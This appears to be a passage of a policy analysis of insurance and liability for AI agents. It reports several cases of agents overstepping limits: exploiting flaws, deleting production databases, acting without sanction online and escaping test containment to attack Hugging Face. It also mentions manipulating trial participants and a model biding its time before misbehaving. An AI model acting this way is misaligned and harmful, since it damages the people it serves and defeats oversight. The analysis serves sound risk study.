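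Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance normally spreads large losses around the world, but this helps less if insurers everywhere have customers on the same model. CSIS thinks this shared reliance on one model makes AI harder to insure than computer networks, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. That contrast seems too strong, because in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at thousands of businesses at once, as CSIS mentions, and insurers still sell cyber cover.

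### What the new exclusions remove

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries they cause to other people, damage to other people's property, and some other claims such as defamation. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so they covered it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Most of what insurers might have to pay for agents still falls under policies that weren't designed for agents, according to an industry report described in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026).

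In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
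- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a policy for finished products and completed work.

The exclusion defines generative AI broadly. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the definition as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can produce content or responses, such as text, images or code. The definition depends on what the model can do, not on what it did in a particular case. The exclusion would therefore probably apply to a medicine-ordering agent that presses the wrong button, because the language model inside it can write text, even though the agent wrote none when it made the error.

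Deployers cannot avoid the exclusion by using somebody else's model. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*, a law firm's guide, warns that it does not matter whether a business built or bought the AI tool, and that incidental use may be enough for the exclusion to apply. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. The insurer could refuse a claim arising from that estimate.

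Losing general liability cover changes little for many agents, however, because that insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses, such as the restaurant's lost wedding booking. The start-up behind the assistant would need errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays for financial losses caused by faulty services. AI exclusions in those policies are therefore a bigger threat to most deployers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced complete AI exclusions for errors-and-omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. CSIS quotes a Berkley filing whose exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business might lose its cover if a victim merely alleged that AI was involved.

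### Permission to exclude and actual exclusion

American insurers usually need to file changes to their standard policies with state regulators. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage. PYMNTS reported that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests and that the applicants included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the *Financial Times*, also lists AIG and Great American as applicants.

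Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not add it to any policy. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, which found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them were in force, up from none in mid-2025. These figures count filings rather than policies, so an insurer that files the same exclusion in 40 states adds at least 40 to the total, whether it then attaches the exclusion to all of its policies or to very few.

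Exclusions also take time to reach customers, because most business policies last a year and insurers normally change them at renewal. A policy that began in December 2025 would keep its old wording until December 2026. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Jergler that the filings probably meant insurers would use the exclusions soon. By mid-November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and that most customers had not checked their cover.

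Many businesses may be wrong about whether their insurance covers AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

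The exclusions have critics within the industry. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping cover available.

Some statistics make the gap in coverage look wider than it is. CSIS reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance that marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy that covers each risk, and some policies, such as directors' liability, are not meant to cover physical injuries. The same chart lists coverage for injuries and damage to physical property as available under general and product liability insurance, at least until insurers begin using their new exclusions.

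### Losses without an attacker

Cyber insurance may be a poor fit for AI agents because it usually pays after a security failure, such as a break-in. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), which Carrier Management (2026) republished in August, gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent has permission to be there, so nobody has broken in, but it exploits a flaw itself, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

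Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) explains that whether an insurer pays for a loss caused by an AI agent could depend on how the policy defines terms such as "unauthorized access" and "security failure". CSIS mentions similar advice to security executives to check the definition of "user". If it includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover the agent's actions. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS. Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses this case to explore which insurer would be responsible.

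Cyber insurers have mostly responded by clarifying their policy wording rather than adding exclusions. Reuters spoke to eight executives and found that insurers such as MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. QBE said it would still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. However, some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many organisations at once, like the $190 million year in the example above. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Together, these exclusions would remove cover for many of the losses that distinguish agents from ordinary software.

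Cyber insurers may also need new safety requirements. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that, according to Erin Kenneally, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to promote, since her company, DLTASKOP, aims to help insurers price AI risks. But her general point is plausible, because a second password check meant to keep out strangers does nothing about an agent that already has the password.

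### What a deployer can buy

Specialist policies already exist. CSIS and the Geneva Association describe several:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed standard | Insurer and customer must first agree on a measure, such as an error rate |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
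| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Tampered training data, missing rights to use data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | May not apply to users of another company's AI service |
| CFC | AI risks, named explicitly in seven existing lines of insurance | Added in June 2026 |

PYMNTS reports a wider range of limits for such products, from $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Some insurers attach conditions. Beazley's underwriters, for example, ask customers how they govern their use of AI before offering cover.

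Not all of these policies would satisfy a law meant to protect third parties. Munich Re's policy covers a system's failure to meet its performance target, not harm to third parties. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers businesses that develop or deploy their own models. CSIS thinks insurers find these businesses easier to assess because they control the model, but most agent start-ups build on models they cannot inspect.

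The policy limits are high enough for many agents. A $25 million policy would cover the care-home company's $10 million accident. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, which is six times the highest specialist limit but only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Insurers are therefore much closer to fully covering an ordinary deployer than to doing so for a leading developer.

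However, these limits apply to each customer separately. If a law required 10,000 deployers to carry $10 million each in coverage, insurers would be promising up to $100 billion. They would never expect to pay all of it, but Reuters puts the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025.

Small deployers may not want to buy the cover either. Over 70% of medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included generative AI, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would. Even 10% more may not cover the premium. For a start-up that spends $5,000 a year on insurance, it would add $500, but the policy in the booking example costs $2,500. Businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested, as an insurer worried about adverse selection would expect.

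No insurer seems to have announced a paid claim under a specialist policy for AI agents. This is unsurprising because most of these products are new, but it means buyers have no evidence of how insurers will treat a disputed claim.

### Withdrawal or the start of a new market

CSIS argues that American insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". Many are acquiring the right to refuse cover, rather than offering it to businesses that adopt certain safeguards. Large customers often insist that a business be insured, so losing cover can stop it from using an agent even though no official has decided that the agent is too dangerous.

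Others see the usual start of a new insurance market. Lyons compares the exclusions with those that insurers introduced about twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced. Insurers excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. The specialist AI products suggest that something similar is happening now, and CSIS itself says a market is forming. CSIS worries mainly about how quickly it will mature, since cyber insurance took about 20 years.

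Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO's exclusions removed cyber risks from general liability policies, but that generative AI had no "admitted" replacement in August 2026. An admitted policy comes from an insurer that the state has licensed and whose policies it regulates. Specialist insurers often sell outside that system, which gives them more freedom to cover unusual risks. But if such an insurer fails, the state fund that protects customers of licensed insurers usually does not pay. Many deployers might therefore be unable to meet a mandate that accepted only licensed insurers.

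Replacing silent cover with separate policies could make agents safer, because a separate policy requires the insurer to ask about the agent. An insurer that does not know its customer has an agent cannot charge more for a riskier one. CSIS cites an AIUC estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in silent cover. The danger is that insurers exclude agents from existing policies first and many businesses never buy separate ones. Kenneally says most companies have not bought one.

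If insurers withdrew coverage, it would also affect the wrong businesses. A bank with billions of dollars to lose might cancel a useful agent, while a start-up that sells to consumers and has too little money to pay damages could carry on without insurance, if the law allowed it.

The comparison with cyber insurance fits narrow agents at larger businesses fairly well, since insurers can test those agents and the reported coverage limits are high enough. CSIS's account is more convincing for small firms that run general-purpose agents on another company's model. Policy renewals in late 2026 and 2027 should show how often insurers use the exclusions and how many customers can replace the coverage they lose.

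### Requiring cover that nobody will sell

An insurance mandate for AI agents would become a ban wherever insurers refused to sell coverage. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used insurance in a similar way to reduce Iran's oil exports. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance for accidents such as spills and collisions, and sanctions cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. CSIS recounts that exports fell sharply without a navy having to stop the tankers.

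If insurance is mandatory, an agent that no insurer will cover is effectively banned. A ban is appropriate for an agent that does more harm than good, but an insurer may refuse coverage because it lacks data or already has too many customers on the same model. Neither reason has much to do with how dangerous a particular agent is. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent is worth $2 million a year to patients and causes $100,000 a year in expected harm. If no insurer will cover it, the mandate costs the public a net $1.9 million a year.

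Lawmakers could reduce this risk by delaying the mandate for each kind of agent until several insurers offered the required cover. In the meantime, deployers could post a bond or prove that they had enough assets, although this would favour large companies. Lawmakers could also make insurers share the customers none of them wants, as American states do with high-risk drivers. That works for drivers because their crashes are separate events, whereas 1,000 agents that run on one model could fail together. Insurers forced to share those agents would face a possible $190 million loss, and some might leave the state instead.

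Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a compulsory policy could exclude failures of a shared model. An exclusion would lower premiums, but victims would have no insurance to claim on when such a failure hurt thousands of people at once. Without the exclusion, the cost of a policy in the example would rise from about $2,200 to $17,100, excluding the insurer's staff costs.

As a compromise, developers could pay for failures of a shared model, while deployers' insurers covered everything else. Insurers could then base their prices on permissions and approval steps, which they can inspect. A developer with cover like OpenAI's could pay for the $190 million failure. But with 10,000 deployers, the same failure would cost $1.9 billion, and the developer would have to pay most of that itself or rely on a government backstop. Like other liability on developers, liability for shared failures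 would encourage the developer to tighten its controls over deployers.

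## Harms too large or too deliberate for liability and insurance

Some failures could cost more than any company and its insurers could pay. Beyond that point, the threat of damages gives nobody a reason to prevent further harm. Damages also do little to deter people who mean to cause harm, or businesses whose victims cannot tell who harmed them.

### Damages that nobody can pay

Suppose a company uses an agent to install software updates on hospital networks across the country. The company has $50 million in assets and $50 million of insurance. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent disables the networks and causes $10 billion of harm. If p is the chance of an accident, h is the harm, and A is the company's assets plus its cover, the company and its insurer together expect to pay:

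Expected payment = p × the smaller of h and A

That comes to $100,000 a year (0.001 × $100 million), while the expected harm is $10 million a year.

Installing updates in one region at a time might limit the harm to $1 billion. This would reduce expected harm by $9 million a year but save the company and its insurer nothing, because they would lose the whole $100 million either way. Halving the chance of an accident would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save them only $50,000.

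Compulsory insurance helps with small firms that cannot pay because it raises A, but it can raise A only by as much as insurers are willing to cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover an advanced developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Much above $500 million, probably no insurer would sell coverage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. A $500 million policy would cover 0.5% of that. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much.

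### Punishing near misses

Weil's main answer is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial that cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those participants for their losses. Weil would add punitive damages beyond those losses, because a system that would deceive people might have done something much worse.

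If there are k near misses for every catastrophe, a court could charge the company H/k for each near miss, where H is the harm from the catastrophe. On average, the company would then pay as much as if it had paid for the catastrophe itself. This works only if the company can pay H/k. If it can pay at most $500 million per near miss, the method could cover harms of up to $500 billion when there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only up to $5 billion when there are 10.

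Nobody knows the real ratio. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports that the research group METR documented 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour by agents from all the major developers. CSIS reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Such warnings seem fairly common. But many of these incidents harmed nobody who could sue, and an AI system that waited for a good opportunity before misbehaving might give no warning. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the method fails for risks without warning shots.

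American law also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had cost the victim $5 million, the punitive award would probably not exceed about $45 million, and it would take more than 2,200 such awards to match the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. Courts may consider harm that the victim narrowly escaped, but in 2007 the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include most of the people a catastrophe would have hurt.

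The proposal could apply to deployers, but it would add little for small ones. In states such as California and New York, which do not let insurers pay punitive damages, the care-home company with $10 million of cover would have only its own $100,000 at stake. Even 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would then address no more than $100 million of harm. Heavy penalties for near misses would also give every company a reason to hide them. CSIS instead wants an anonymous database of near misses like the one for American aviation, which pilots use partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment.

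### Sharing the bill, as nuclear operators do

Developers could also be liable for one another's catastrophes. Weil's model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranges compensation for nuclear accidents in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
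| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

After a $5 billion nuclear accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would pay about $47 million for each reactor they own. The scheme runs until the end of 2065 and covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. It can also pay quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

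It is less clear that the second layer makes reactors safer. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that this layer splits costs equally among all large reactors, so an owner whose carelessness caused the accident pays no more per reactor than anyone else. A scheme for AI could avoid this by making the responsible developer pay first. Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $20 billion, and one causes a $100 billion catastrophe. Sharing raises what victims receive from $20 billion to the full $100 billion, but the responsible developer loses $20 billion either way, so its incentive to be careful does not change.

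The other four developers now have $20 billion each at stake, so they have a strong reason to watch their competitor. They would also need a way to inspect its work and penalise it, as nuclear operators have through their shared institute and insurer. AI companies guard their research closely, and they might use joint safety rules to keep newcomers out. Deployers would have almost no incentive to monitor each other. If 10,000 of them shared a $1 billion loss, each would owe $100,000, which would hardly justify the expense of inspecting all the others.

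CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily to AI. There are few reactors, their locations are known and one federal agency regulates them, while one AI model may run inside products from thousands of businesses. Lawmakers would also have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, and disputes over such definitions can last years. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

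The Price-Anderson Act also limits what operators owe. Weil objects that such a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. The Act is a poor precedent for abolishing controls, because nobody may run a reactor without a federal licence.

### The government as insurer of last resort

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires the government to share very large losses with insurers. According to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026), the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses reach a threshold. These conditions have never been met. The programme expires at the end of 2027. The House and Senate have passed different bills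 to renew it, and the Senate's would extend it until 2034.

Under the current rules, each insurer pays for losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, plus 20% of any losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $2 billion in terrorism losses would pay $560 million, and the government would pay the remaining $1.44 billion. Total payments stop at $100 billion a year. Weil says Congress could set a different limit for AI.

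A similar programme could keep AI insurance on sale and compensate victims, but it would not make anyone more careful. It might make people less careful, since insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's backing. CSIS cites a report on insuring agents by Trout and colleagues, which warns that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard. CSIS prefers layers like those for nuclear power, with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. If the pool held $20 billion, taxpayers would still have to cover almost $80 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe.

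Trout suggests that a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on risk. If the government charged a developer $100 million a year for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer would save $50 million a year by halving the chance. But officials would need a credible estimate of that chance, which would take the same expertise as regulating the developer directly. Catastrophe bonds could spread some of the cost to investors, who earn a high return but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that reinsurers already use these bonds for natural disasters and cyberattacks. The bonds would increase the money available to cover losses without giving investors direct control over safety.

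### A mutual insurer for a few developers

Trout's narrow mandate would require each of the few developers of the most advanced models to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and systemic failures from the widespread use of agents. Developers could not meet this requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent.

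Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. The mutual could borrow engineers from the developers and would return any surplus to them. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

Two billion dollars is only 2% of AIUC's $100 billion estimate. Trout replies that beyond a certain level of damages, a higher limit would probably not make companies much more careful. That may be true of precautions such as hiring more security staff, but is doubtful for a decision to delay a profitable product by a year. The mandate may help more by making developers pay for the risk now, because an overconfident executive can ignore a catastrophe that may never happen, but not a yearly premium of $100 million.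 The mutual would have to resist its owners' wish for low premiums, so Trout would require it to have a high financial-strength rating.

Under the broad mandate that Trout rejects, insurers would each provide around $100 million of cover and would probably exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Apart from punitive damages, the proposals for very large harms would mostly put the burden on developers, insurers or taxpayers, so they do not support relying on deployers' liability alone.

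### Deployers who intend the harm

Suppose a fraudster builds an agent and expects to steal $2 million with it. If the fraudster has a 5% chance of being caught and owns only $20,000 that a court could seize, the expected damages are $1,000, which is too little to deter the theft. Insurance does not help, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, and California law forbids insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts. Without such rules, people could buy cover for crimes they planned to commit.

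The exclusion depends on what the policyholder intended. If a criminal tricks a clinic's agent into sending out patients' records, the clinic did not intend the harm, so its policy might still pay. Liability can then lead the clinic to protect its agent better, but it does not deter the criminal.

A law could require insurers to compensate victims of intentional harm and then reclaim the money from the policyholder. This would help the victims of insured deployers, but most criminals would not buy a policy, or would buy one under a false name. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can find them. That is difficult when they work from abroad, and even harder when a foreign government protects them.

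Agents may also make crime worthwhile for more people. CSIS describes a 2026 extortion attack in which a person chose the target and an agent did everything else. It quotes William Altman of the risk-modelling company CyberCube as saying that having to pay a team used to limit how many attacks were worth carrying out.

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay when they negligently supply criminals, but like other liability on developers, this would encourage developer controls rather than replace them.

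### Harm that is permanent, widespread or untraceable

Courts routinely award damages for deaths, and the threat of those awards can make a solvent company careful, even though money cannot undo a death. Permanent harm is a bigger problem when it is unprecedented. Trout points out that insurers often learn about smaller risks from claims, but cannot wait for claims to learn about catastrophes. Weil adds that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser disaster might still leave the courts unable to function.

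Some harms have no single cause. Suppose thousands of people use agents to file benefit applications, and the extra applications add three weeks to everybody's wait. Each agent may have acted legally and done what its user wanted, and no applicant could show that a particular deployer caused the delay. Weil cites misinformation and election interference as other harms unlikely to lead to a successful claim. A developer might not recognise the problem, because each application looks normal. Limits on automated applications, set by the public agency that receives them, would probably work better than liability or developer controls.

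In other cases, victims know that an agent harmed them but not whose agent it was. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify its maker. The court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. If three companies had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market for shopping agents, they could divide $1 million of untraceable losses the same way. But the drug was essentially the same from every maker, while one shopping agent may be ten times as dangerous as another. A careful company with half the market would pay $500,000 even if its agent had caused almost none of the harm.

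Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers compensation funds for harm that crosses borders. Like vaccine-injury programmes, these funds could pay people without a lawsuit over fault. They could help someone harmed by a medical chatbot that a local company built on a foreign developer's model. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI products in this way, and doubts that rival countries would agree on a global scheme. A flat fee on companies would charge careful and careless ones the same rate. Trout criticises the American oil-spill fund for this, because it relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Trout thinks such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

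### When ordinary precautions prevent catastrophes

Weil replies that insurance can reduce catastrophic risk even if nobody can insure the catastrophe. Better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents prevent ordinary losses as well as extreme ones. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in the software meant to contain them, and the same flaw could have contributed to a much worse incident.

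The argument works when a precaution prevents enough ordinary losses to justify its cost. If monitoring costs $2 million a year and prevents $3 million of insured losses, an insurer will want it, and any reduction in catastrophic risk comes at no extra cost. But if a stronger system costs $20 million and prevents $4 million of insured losses and $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, the insurer has no reason to ask for it, even though the total harm prevented far exceeds the cost.

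Some precautions have almost no effect on ordinary claims. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons does not prevent a booking assistant's usual mistakes, so removing it would barely change the claims a deployer's insurer receives. Other precautions could make a catastrophe worse. If insurers gave discounts for using the most reliable model, routine errors would fall, but more deployers would depend on the same model and could fail together. Fixing small errors could also remove warnings of larger ones, and losing those warnings would weaken Weil's punitive damages.

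Weil's reply is therefore most convincing for security and containment at developers, and for tight permissions at deployers. For example, a company that limits its hospital agent to one region at a time also prevents smaller failures from spreading.

### What developer controls can still do

Developers can refuse access before any harm occurs, whether or not the customer has money or good intentions. Refusal is more valuable when a customer could do more harm with the model. Suppose 100,000 businesses want a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and one of them would use it to cause $10 billion of damage. The developer's screening has a 90% chance of catching that business, but it also wrongly excludes 1,000 others, which lose $50,000 each, or $50 million in total. Even if a refused attacker had a 90% chance of finding an equally good model elsewhere, screening would prevent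 an average of $900 million of harm. If that business could cause only $1 million of damage, the same screening would prevent an average of $90,000 of harm and still cost $50 million.

This supports strict controls on a few dangerous abilities and light ones on booking assistants. Where restricted access gives defenders a head start, they may need to finish repairs before the flaws become public. An analysis that CSIS cites found that the time from disclosure to exploitation had fallen from over two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. But restrictions make insurance harder. The same analysis warned that insurers cannot judge the risk of models they cannot examine, so developers should give insurers' testers access even when most customers don't have it.

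Developers can misjudge the danger. Screening customers also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests. Developers also have a financial reason to grant access. Suppose a customer would pay $50 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer could lose at most $20 billion, its expected liability is only $20 million, so it expects to gain $30 million by accepting the customer. The limit on what a company can pay distorts a developer's decisions just as it distorts a deployer's.

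For the most dangerous abilities, someone other than the developer should set minimum rules and check that the developer follows them. Governments can also restrict access themselves. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Officials can misjudge too, or favour some companies over others, so they should give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals.

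A developer cannot recall a downloadable model after discovering that it has a dangerous ability, so publishing one needs more scrutiny than accepting any single customer.
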